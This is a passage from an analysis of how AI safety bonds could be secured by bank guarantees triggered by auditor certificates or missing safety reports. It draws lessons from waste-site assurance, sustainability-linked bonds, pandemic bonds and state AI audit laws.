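The auditors contrasted this with "captive" insurance, which an operator buys from an insurer owned by its own corporate group. A large part of one captive insurer's assets was money its parent company owed it. If the parent went bankrupt, the insurer would probably fail too, so the risk could be close to the full 5%. The same problem could arise with an AI developer's bank if it had lent heavily to AI companies and a fall in the industry hurt them all at once.

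Three incidents are too few to give a failure rate. The same audit also describes a different kind of problem with surety bonds. An insurance company refused to honor a performance bond for closing a site, and the state litigated for years before receiving $2.4 million, including interest. The federal form for such a bond requires the surety to close the site or pay once the regulator notifies it of a violation. If this bond followed that form, its simple trigger did not prevent a long dispute, and the independence of a bank's promise may matter more than the brevity of the notice. According to the audit, Minnesota's pollution agency liked letters of credit because they cover the full cost and are easy to draw on, but it noted that banks may choose not to renew them and that they reduce the operator's ability to borrow.

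The most common failure was missing financial assurance, which had little to do with the wording of any instrument. In the auditors' sample of hazardous-waste facilities, 19% had none. Most of these operators appear not to have complied, often because they were in financial trouble, and enforcement had not fixed the problem. Three-quarters of the partly filled trust funds in the sample also held too little, in most cases because the operator had run into financial difficulties.

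Security is easier to get from a company while the company still wants something. Under the federal rules, the operator of a new site must submit its letter of credit at least 60 days before the site first receives hazardous waste. A law requiring AI safety bonds could likewise make developers provide the guarantee before they release a model, rather than after someone has begun to doubt its safeguards.

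### Companies that vouch for themselves

More than a third of the facilities in the 2001 sample used neither a bank nor an insurer. Their owners relied on a financial test, which lets a company with strong accounts promise to pay for closure itself, or on a guarantee from a related company that passes the test.

To pass, a company needs tangible net worth (its assets minus its debts, leaving out intangibles such as goodwill) of at least $10 million and at least six times the cleanup costs it is covering. A company with $20 million of these costs would therefore need

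6 × $20 million = $120 million.

The company must also have either an investment-grade credit rating or enough working capital and sound enough financial ratios. Most of its assets usually have to be in the United States. Every year, its chief financial officer sends the regulator a letter with the figures, along with reports from an independent accountant.

| | Letter of credit | Company's own promise |
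|---|---|---|
| If the operator goes bankrupt | The bank pays | A related company pays if it gave a guarantee; otherwise the public may have to |
| Renewal | Automatic, unless the bank gives 120 days' notice | The company must submit new figures every year |
| What the regulator has to check | The text of the letter and whether the bank is properly regulated | The company's accounts and its cleanup costs at other sites |
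| Cost to the operator | Bank fees and less room to borrow | Little beyond the annual paperwork |

A company that stops meeting the test must arrange other security within 120 days after the end of its financial year. It then has to ask a bank for a letter of credit just after its finances have deteriorated, when the bank is most likely to refuse or demand collateral.

EPA Office of Inspector General's *Significant Data Quality Deficiencies Impede EPA’s Ability to Ensure Companies Can Pay* (2016) tried to measure how reliable these promises were. Companies were supposed to cover about $9.1 billion of costs in this way at 669 sites and facilities. The EPA's records showed no assurance for $3.8 billion of this and too little for another $2.3 billion, so the apparent gap was

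$3.8 billion + $2.3 billion = $6.1 billion,

or about two-thirds of the total. The records also showed $577 million in promises that had expired.

The EPA disagreed with these figures, although it could not offer better ones. Its managers believed that state or regional offices held many of the missing documents and that nobody had entered them in the national databases. Some facilities listed as having no assurance may have been using another instrument, such as a letter of credit. The $6.1 billion therefore reflects missing records as well as missing money. The inspectors also looked only at companies' own promises, so the figures cannot show that operators with letters of credit did better.

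There is good reason to expect letters of credit to be more reliable than a company's own promise. A letter of credit stays in force if an official forgets about it, while a promise lapses unless the company renews it and somebody checks. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported that the EPA's databases had no field that would let staff search accurately for expired promises, and that the permit office could name only one person at the agency who could analyze the data in depth.

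The regulator also has to know what else a company has promised, because the company might have enough money to close any one of its ten sites but not all of them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017) found that most of the rules it reviewed did not require companies to disclose these liabilities in full, and that the EPA did not verify all of them. In a survey covering all ten EPA regions, 70% of respondents said a lack of staff training and expertise was a moderate or extreme barrier to managing financial assurance.

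GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had already recommended in 2005 that the EPA revise its financial tests if it continued to accept them, and the EPA responded by seeking advice from an advisory board. Some federal agencies do not accept companies' own promises. The EPA considered a similar ban for hardrock mines, along with an alternative that would have kept a financial test, but it decided on 1 December 2017 not to issue final rules. Later that month, the inspectors recommended that the EPA study the cost of no longer accepting such promises in its cleanup programs.

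A bank's promise adds protection even when the developer is rich. A large AI developer might easily pass a financial test for a $100 million commitment, but passing would only show that it could pay. If the developer disputed the breach, the trust would still have to sue it.

The biggest difference between financial security for a waste site and an AI safety bond is the purpose of the money. The regulator can estimate the cost of closing a waste site, collect that sum, hire a contractor and return what is left. A harmless lapse in a developer's safeguards leaves no similar cost to cover, so the $100 million has to be a penalty or an agreed price for the breach, and the waste rules contain no method for setting the amount. A regulator can also send inspectors to see whether an operator has sealed a landfill, whereas a safety trust would depend on an auditor with access to the developer's systems.

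### Enel misses a target

A sustainability-linked bond is a company bond that normally pays investors a higher rate of interest if the company misses a stated environmental or social target. The company can spend the borrowed money on anything, unlike the issuer of a green bond, which is supposed to spend it on environmental projects.

Enel, an Italian electricity company, sold the first prominent example in September 2019. It borrowed $1.5 billion for five years at 2.65%. The rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if renewable sources made up less than 55% of Enel's generating capacity at the end of 2021. An outside auditor had to certify the result, and Enel met the target.

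It missed a later one. In several other bonds, Enel had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generated in 2023. In 2024 it reported 160 grams, about 8% too much. Enel attributed the miss partly to the energy crisis, during which the Italian government had wanted coal plants to produce more power. The bonds made no exception for this, and the interest rate went up by 0.25 percentage points on more than €10 billion of debt. The extra cost was therefore at least

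€10 billion × 0.0025 = €25 million a year.

Enel's ordinary net income for 2023 was about €6.5 billion, so the penalty was roughly 0.4% of one year's profit.

The trigger itself worked well. Enel published a figure that determined the interest rate, so investors did not have to prove a loss or argue about whether the government was to blame. An AI developer might accept a similar arrangement for something it can count, such as the days between releasing a model and publishing its safety report.

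Some bonds also raise the interest rate if the company fails to publish its figure, or the verifier's report on it, by the deadline. Without this clause, a company that expected a bad result could save money by not reporting it. An AI safety bond that pays out after a bad audit would need the same protection, because the developer could otherwise avoid paying by never letting the auditor finish.

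Researchers have been less impressed by the targets and penalties. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability?*, compared sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary ones and found that issuers often saved more in interest by selling the linked bond than they could lose by missing the target. Suppose a company sells a ten-year bond at a rate 0.1 percentage points below what it would otherwise have paid, and the rate rises by 0.25 points for the last two years if it misses its target. As a share of the amount borrowed, and ignoring the timing of the payments, it saves

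10 × 0.1% = 1%

and risks losing

2 × 0.25% = 0.5%.

The company makes a net gain even if it does nothing to meet the target. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) points to late target dates, which leave few years of higher interest, and to options that let the company repay the bond early to avoid some of the penalty. Bloomberg reporters examined more than 100 of these bonds in 2022 and concluded that most had targets that were weak, irrelevant or already met.

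An AI developer that volunteered for a safety bond could also choose an easy promise. It could offer $100 million as security for publishing a report that it already planned to publish, and receive favorable attention. The bond might still be useful, because the developer could otherwise change its mind, but the trust should not treat the bond's size as evidence that the promise is demanding. A lump sum would at least avoid the problem of late target dates, because the developer would owe the full amount whether it broke its promise in the first month or the last.

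The bondholders earn a higher rate when the company fails to keep its promise, so the rate gives them no financial reason to press it to succeed. A safety trust that could keep $100 million after a breach would have a similar but stronger conflict of interest, because it would also decide whether to demand the money.

### Twelve weeks into a pandemic

Payouts under the World Bank's pandemic bonds depended on figures that neither the borrower nor the investors produced. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of the bonds to support a new fund for disease outbreaks in the world's poorest countries, and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors received high interest, at 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the safer class of bonds and 11.1 points above it on the riskier class. In return, they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain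 conditions. The catastrophe bonds proposed for AI follow the same general design.

Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of a coronavirus outbreak before it could trigger a payout. Deaths had to exceed a threshold, with at least 20 in a second country, and cases still had to be growing according to a statistical formula. AIR Worldwide, which models disasters for insurers, applied these conditions to data published by the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments did not have to show what the outbreak had cost them.

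Covid-19 was therefore a fairly direct test. Counting from 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of the first cases, the twelve weeks ended on 24 March 2020. By then, the WHO had already declared an international emergency, on 30 January, and had begun calling the outbreak a pandemic, on 11 March. AIR Worldwide confirmed on 17 April that the conditions were satisfied. The safer bonds contributed $37.5 million, the riskier bonds contributed their full $95 million, and the derivatives supplied the rest:

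$37.5 million + $95 million + $63.3 million ≈ $195.8 million.

Later in April, the fund divided this among 64 countries, an average of about $3.1 million each.

Critics had expected the money to come late. Jonas (2019), a former World Bank economist, had argued in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola* that money does the most good early in an outbreak, while these conditions made countries wait until the disease had spread. Her example was the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. It eventually killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because only a handful of the deaths were in another country.

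The bank defended the bonds by saying it had designed them for large outbreaks that crossed borders. It had a separate cash fund for earlier emergencies, which provided money for the Ebola response. Waiting also kept the bonds from paying out on outbreaks that soon faded, and investors would presumably have wanted even more interest without that protection. This explains the strict conditions but does little to answer Jonas's complaint about timing. The bonds paid exactly when their terms required, and by then almost every country was already dealing with the virus. The World Bank abandoned its plans for a second issue in 2020.

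Adding conditions to a trigger makes it harder to collect money by mistake, but also harder to collect when something has really gone wrong. Suppose a bond has five conditions, and each has a 90% chance of being met in time during a serious outbreak. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the bond pays in time is only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Real conditions tend to occur together, so the true figure would usually be higher, but it cannot exceed the chance of the least likely condition. A developer negotiating a safety bond might ask for a second auditor's opinion, a waiting period and a regulator's confirmation. Each would sound reasonable on its own, but together they could delay payment so long that the bond was little better than a lawsuit.

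Delay probably does less damage to a safety bond than it did to the pandemic fund, because a safety bond is mainly meant to make the developer lose money, and a late payout still does that. The source of the data matters more. Countries that tested few people for Covid-19 reported few cases, which could only make the fund's payout conditions harder to meet. A developer that ran few safety tests would likewise have few failures to report, so a bond that paid only on reported failures would reward it for testing less.

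## Could a published audit finding trigger payment?

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to publish what the auditor finds. These developers could not lawfully avoid a bad finding by refusing an audit, and a safety trust could base a demand on the published report. But legislators designed the report to inform the public, and a bank would find it hard to use as a trigger document.

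### What the Illinois auditor examines

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes it as the first state AI law in the United States to require independent auditors. The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

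Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10, on safety frameworks. The narrow wording looks deliberate, because the drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law, including elsewhere in the same subsection. Lawyers have nonetheless described the audit as covering the whole Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with "the Act's obligations", and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* to compliance with the Illinois law.

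Section 10 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't directly cover the Act's separate rules on reporting serious incidents, filing an annual disclosure statement or protecting whistleblowers.

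Incident reporting is the least clear of these exclusions. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, so an auditor checking compliance with it would examine some of the conduct involved in incident reporting. Section 17 lets developers follow an equivalent federal regime instead, but only if that regime's audits cover incident reporting, which suggests that some drafters thought the Illinois audit did too. A court might give this some weight, but a trust would be unwise to base a $100 million demand on it.

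The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and explain any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither phrase. An auditor might reasonably conclude that a developer substantially complied over the year even though it switched off an important safeguard for a week. Another developer might fail over paperwork, such as not publishing its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Section 10 requires. If the bond paid whenever the auditor found a lack of substantial compliance, the second developer could lose $100 million over a file format while the first paid nothing.

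The developer also writes much of the standard the auditor applies. It can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that removed a safeguard from its framework in March and switched it off in April might pass the audit, even if it had promised the safety trust to keep that safeguard running for two years. The trust therefore needs an auditor to check the safeguards listed in its agreement with the developer, even if the framework no longer includes them.

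### Who signs the report, and when it appears

The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but it may not condition "any payment or the amount of any payment" on the results. The natural reading of this sentence allows a safety bond, because the sentence is about compensating the auditor and the bond money goes to the trust. Out of context, though, the quoted words would seem to prohibit any payment that depends on an audit, so a careful developer would still ask a lawyer. The trust should never share the money with the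 auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it normally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The trust could not get the removed information through a public-records request, because the Act exempts any unredacted report and working papers that the state holds.

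The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might not publish the first report until well into 2029, or later if it and the auditor argued over drafts. If the developer then failed to publish, it would face a civil penalty, but only the Illinois attorney general could seek it, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. The trust would need its own contract to make the auditor report on time.

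### Other documents that auditors may produce

California has so far concentrated on regulating auditors. Two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 set what his office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, though an audit may reduce their legal liability.

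Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with California law must register with the state from January 2029. Registered auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must cover the audit's scope, its results and measures to fix any problems. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these credentialed auditors inside AI companies.

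These rules could help a trust choose a credible auditor, but the report they require would not work much better as a trigger document than the Illinois one. An audit of a private promise to a trust might also fall outside the registration law, which concerns compliance with state law. Another new California law, SB 1119, does require some audits, but Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes these as child-safety audits of companies that run chatbots.

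Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. An embedded evaluator could probably spot a disabled safeguard much sooner than an annual auditor, but the trust could collect on that discovery only if the evaluator had agreed to put it in a signed document.

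### What can an auditor honestly certify?

An auditor's confidence depends on how much time and access it has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this explicit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain, and Brundage's organization, AVERI, helped found a forum for AI evaluators and so has an interest in more auditing. Still, the levels are useful for deciding what an auditor could state in a certificate.

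| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between the company's documents and its actual practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
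| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

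In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and AAL-2 as possible within months, given some investment. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The example conclusions are all favorable to the company, but payment under a bond requires an unfavorable one, which is often easier to support. An auditor would need records covering the whole year to certify that a filter ran all year, but only reliable evidence about one day to certify that it was off on 3 March. An inexpensive audit would miss many breaches, but the auditor could still soundly certify a breach it found.

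The greater risk is that the auditor examines the wrong system. A developer may run several versions of a model at once, with different filters for different customers, and can change these settings without changing the model. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the models it examines are the ones customers are using. This reduces the risk of an honest mistake, such as testing an outdated version. The fraud exception gives the developer no remedy for such mistakes. The extra few hundred thousand dollars for AAL-2 seems well spent when $100 million depends on the result.

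Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before an audit's results come out. If the certificate had to state that the safeguard "is not in operation", the developer could make that untrue by switching the safeguard back on before the auditor signed. The certificate should therefore give the dates on which the safeguard was off.

### Testing a trigger clause

Suppose the developer and the trust start with this wording, in a guarantee subject to URDG 758:

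> The bank will pay up to $100 million on presentation of an independent auditor's published report finding that the developer has not substantially complied with its safety obligations.

Under Article 3(f) of the ICC's rules, terms such as "independent", "qualified" and "competent" exclude only the applicant and the beneficiary from issuing the document. The trust's own law firm or a rival developer could therefore write the report. The article doesn't mention related companies, so a subsidiary of the developer might also count. The Illinois independence rules wouldn't help because they are not part of the guarantee, so the guarantee has to name the auditor.

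Illinois requires a developer to retain an auditor every year but allows it to change firms. If the guarantee names Firm A and the developer hires Firm B for the second year, the trust can't use Firm B's report to demand payment. The developer should therefore promise in the underlying agreement to keep Firm A for the life of the bond.

Firm A might also resign or close. The parties could then amend the guarantee to name another firm, but the bank would ordinarily act on the developer's instructions, and a developer expecting a bad report has little reason to give them. A safer guarantee would name a reserve firm at the start, or let a specified outside body appoint a successor in a signed notice that the trust presents with its demand. If no firm took the job within, say, 60 days, the bank could pay the money into a holding fund, much as happens when a waste-site operator fails to replace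 an expiring letter of credit.

Finding a reserve auditor may be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR, one of the best-known evaluators, at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

Suppose the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the developer "substantially complied, except that its biological-weapons filter was off for nine days". The trust would regard this as the breach it wanted to punish. But the bank would probably reject the demand, because the clause requires a finding that the developer did not substantially comply. If the clause instead covered any "material deviation", this report would trigger payment, but so might a report of late paperwork.

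The auditor might also be unable to reach a conclusion because the developer withheld its logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. A bank examiner cannot draw that inference, so the guarantee's terms would also have to allow payment on a statement that the developer had refused access.

The published report might read "[redacted] was not in operation from 3 to 12 March". The developer might have a good security reason for hiding which filter failed, but if the guarantee covers only certain safeguards, the bank cannot tell whether this was one of them. A clause that depends on the published copy effectively lets the developer, as the applicant, edit the document that triggers payment.

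The public summary is even less suitable. The developer publishes it, and the Act prohibits materially misleading statements but doesn't require the auditor to approve the wording. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that such a summary is fair. Readers could then trust the summary more, but it might still omit the detail the bank needs.

The trust cannot present a finding published online by emailing the bank a link, because the bank has no duty to visit a website. Under Article 14, a guarantee that does not specify paper or electronic presentation requires paper. If the guarantee allows electronic documents, the bank must be able to verify the file's apparent sender and that the file is complete and unaltered. A file that the bank cannot verify in this way is treated as never presented.

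A page printed from a website avoids these problems, but if the guarantee requires the lead auditor's signature, the bank may question whether the page is signed, since the ICC's definition refers to a signature on an original. The guarantee could expressly accept unsigned printouts, but anyone can alter a file before printing it, and the bank would not normally be responsible for spotting the change.

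An audit report might be published after the guarantee expires. If the auditor delivers its report to the developer on 15 December 2029, Illinois law gives the developer until 14 January 2030 to publish it, which is too late for a guarantee that expires on 31 December. The trust could submit its demand in December and tell the bank that the report would follow, but Article 14 requires the trust to complete the presentation before the guarantee expires.

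The opposite danger is that an old report could trigger payment. Article 15 allows the auditor's document to be dated before the trust was entitled to demand payment, so a report about last year's model, written before the bank issued the guarantee, might satisfy the draft clause. The guarantee needs to specify the period in which the breach must have occurred.

### The report or a one-sentence certificate?

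The parties could fix many of these problems by naming the auditor, requiring an unredacted copy and extending the guarantee's life. But a bank examiner would still have to find the answer in a long technical report. The rule against conflicting data also applies within a single document, so a slip on page 60 could lead the bank to reject the demand despite a clear finding on page 12. An estimate of repair costs in the report could also lead to rejection, just as a low figure in the trust's own statement could.

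The full report has some advantages as a trigger. Illinois already requires it, and outsiders can check the reasoning in the published version. The auditor also cannot give the bank a different conclusion from the one it publishes. If payment required a separate certificate, an auditor might publish a damning report but decline to sign the certificate. The trust would then have good evidence for a lawsuit but no right to immediate payment.

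A separate certificate is still better, provided the auditor agrees at the outset to issue it whenever it makes the relevant finding. Illinois allows developers to impose confidentiality rules on auditors, so the developer would have to permit the auditor to send the certificate to the trust. The revised clause might read:

> The bank will pay up to $100 million if the trust presents three paper documents by 30 June 2030: its signed demand, its signed statement of how the developer broke the safety agreement, and a certificate signed on behalf of Firm A. The certificate must take this form: "Safeguard ___ in the schedule was off for users of Model M for more than 24 consecutive hours, starting on ___." The starting date must fall between 1 January 2028 and 30 December 2029.

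A short schedule to the guarantee would identify each safeguard by number. The public would see only that safeguard 3 had failed, while the developer and the trust would know which filter that was. The examiner would check the signature, the model's name, the safeguard number and the date, and would not have to decide whether the lapse was "substantial".

The expiry date is six months after the two-year promise ends, so the auditor has time to finish and the trust has time to correct any defective papers. The certificate also does not depend on when the developer publishes the Illinois report or whether the developer later follows a federal regime instead.

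This version covers fewer kinds of breach. A developer could leave a filter on but make it much less effective, and the auditor could not honestly certify that it was off. The parties could add a measurable trigger, such as the filter blocking less than 95% of a set of test questions. That would cover weak filters, but the auditor would have to keep the questions secret from the developer and show that they were a fair test. For a first bond, it seems wiser to cover a few safeguards whose status somebody can check than to try to cover everything meant by "safe".

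The clause also doesn't cover a developer that obstructs the audit. A second permitted certificate could state that the developer refused the auditor access to specified logs for more than 30 days after a written request. Hiding the evidence would then put the same $100 million at risk, so the developer would have little reason to do it. The agreement would have to list the records in advance, or an auditor could make an unreasonable request and use the developer's refusal to trigger payment.

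### When the auditor's wording costs its client $100 million

Even an honest auditor may hesitate to sign a finding that would cost its client $100 million. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which may discourage them from reporting unwelcome findings. They also warn of "rubber stamping", which they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

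A bond would add to this pressure. Suppose the developer could replace its auditor with one that it considered 10 percentage points less likely to certify a breach. If it expected to lose the full sum after a certificate, the change would be worth

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million,

or about ten times the rough cost of an AAL-2 audit. The Illinois rules prohibit paying for a favorable result, but they don't stop a developer from hiring a different firm next year.

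The auditor might respond by softening its language rather than lying, for example by writing that the filter "showed periods of reduced availability" instead of saying that it was off. If the bond paid on the Illinois report itself, people who had nothing to do with the bond would also learn less from the public report about the developer's safety.

Fixing the auditor for the whole term would remove the threat of replacement during the bond. The developer could also place all the auditor's fees in escrow at the start, for release when the auditor delivers each year's work, whatever it concludes. The auditor might still want business from the developer after the bond ended, so it also helps if the firm has other clients. In other fields, a common benchmark treats a single client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. With a $1 million fee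 and a 15% limit, the firm would need annual fees of at least

$1 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ $6.7 million.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI can easily stay below these limits, because there are so few frontier developers to serve as clients.

Someone other than the developer could pay the auditor. The paper mentions insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry, but it reports little evidence on how well these alternatives work and does not choose one. The trust would be a poor choice, because the auditor would then depend on the party that receives the money if the audit finds a breach. A levy looks more neutral, but a single developer and trust could not set one up alone.

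The auditor could also sign a certificate every quarter, rather than only when it finds a breach. Each certificate would confirm that the auditor found no lapse, identify a lapse, or state that the auditor could not tell because the developer withheld evidence. Having to choose one of these statements each quarter would make it harder for the auditor to avoid a bad finding by staying silent. The trust would be entitled to payment only if the certificate identified a lapse or described a refusal that the guarantee covered.

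The developer also needs some protection, because the bank will not correct an honest error. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a structured chance to correct factual mistakes in draft findings. The agreement could give the developer ten business days to answer a draft certificate, for example by showing that the auditor had tested the wrong version. The developer's lawyers could also use that time to pressure the auditor. To limit this, the agreement could require both sides to communicate in writing and let the trust read the exchange afterwards.

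An auditor may also fear being sued, since its fee is tiny compared with $100 million. Brundage and colleagues worry that legal risk could lead auditors to refuse the most important work. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. The developer could give similar protection by contract, agreeing to pursue only the trust, not the auditor, if a finding made honestly and properly later proved wrong.

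The parties could keep the Illinois report candid by hiring a different firm for the bond. That firm would test only the safeguards in the schedule, and its certificate would be the only document that could trigger payment. At AAL-2 prices, this might add $1 million a year, or 1% of the $100 million at stake. The Illinois auditor would no longer decide whether its client lost that money, though its report could still give the trust a reason to question a certificate of no lapse.

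## Could a missing safety report trigger payment?

A bank pays a guarantee against documents, and a safety report that the developer never published leaves no document to present. Someone therefore has to sign a statement that the report is missing, or the parties have to write the guarantee so that the bank pays unless the developer presents a document. A missing report still looks easier to prove than a failed safeguard, because anyone can check the developer's website without access to its systems.

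### What developers publish and what they file privately

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model, and the law allows no grace period.

The required contents, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items describes a danger, and only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety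 framework. A developer can put all this in a system card or model card, the document that companies often publish with a new model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The State Assembly's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rules on transparency reports almost word for word.

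The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private reporting. Developers who sign it send their full report on a model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

| | Published | Sent only to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; transparency report by the time of deployment | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days |
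| New York | The same documents; a state list of registered large developers | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code | Summaries, where necessary | Full safety framework and model report |

A trust could not easily find out whether a developer had made the private filings, because the California law exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The public reports would therefore be better to secure.

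A large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document" faces a fine of up to $1 million in California, but only the attorney general can seek it, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had still not published a model card, in apparent violation of promises it had made to the American government and at international summits. Google said a card was coming, and published a short one in mid-April.

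Suppose a trust had held a guarantee securing that promise, and the agreement had required a card "within 14 days after" release. Article 3 of the ICC's URDG 758 excludes the day of release from the count and includes the last day, so Google would have had until 8 April. On 9 April the trust could have truthfully certified that no card existed. By the end of the month that statement would have been false, even though Google had missed the deadline. The certificate should therefore state that Google had not published a card by 8 April.

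Google had also labeled the release "experimental", so it could be disputed whether the model had been deployed at all. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A preview open to the public looks like deployment under that definition, but a developer could argue that it was mainly testing the model on its users. A bond therefore needs a more precise definition.

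Google's later record looks better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated February 2026, the month Google launched the model.

The same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had published a report, called a system card, with the model, but the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards. OpenAI argued that the framework required them only if a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

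A guarantee against a missing report would have paid nothing in that case, which seems right. Suppose the guarantee had instead required a "compliant" report, the word used in California's penalty rule. The trust could then have adopted the Midas Project's reading and certified that there was no compliant report, and the bank would have paid without considering OpenAI's answer.

### The trust signs a certificate

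The trust has to sign a supporting statement anyway, so the simplest design is to make it certify the absence there:

> "The developer had until ___ to publish a safety report for Model M at [web address]. The trust searched that address on ___ and found that no report had appeared there by the deadline."

The bank checks the wording and the dates but does not visit the website. Naming the address matters because a developer might put its report in a blog post or on a page that few people know about. A natural choice would be a page like the list of model cards that Google keeps on the Google DeepMind site.

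This design is inexpensive and needs no help from outsiders, but the only evidence comes from the beneficiary, who wants the money. The fraud exception may stop payment if the beneficiary deliberately lies about the report being missing, but not if it missed the report because it searched carelessly.

The developer could ask for a neutral person, such as a notary, to check the page each day around the deadline and sign the certificate. It could also ask the trust to warn it ten business days before making any demand. If the report is on the wrong page, the developer can then reply with a link.

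The warning is more important under a standby letter of credit, because the ICC's rules for standbys, the *International Standby Practices* (ISP98), do not require the bank to tell the developer about a demand. The developer might first hear of a mistaken demand when the bank asked it to reimburse the $100 million, and sending the bank a link to the safety report would not help by then.

### An official certifies that nothing arrived

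A public official with no financial stake in the payment would be a more credible witness. American courts accept an official's certificate that a diligent search of public records found no entry. An official could similarly certify that a search found no safety report, if there were a register to search.

Neither California nor New York appears to have an official who certifies whether a developer has published its transparency report. The developer posts the report on its own website and does not have to file it with the state. An official could check the website, but so could a notary, and neither law requires an official to certify what is there.

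The state knows whether a developer has filed its private summaries, but a missing summary may not be overdue. California lets a large developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing, so a summary missing in April might not be due until June. New York's office must agree to any alternative schedule, and its current guidance otherwise calls for the summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

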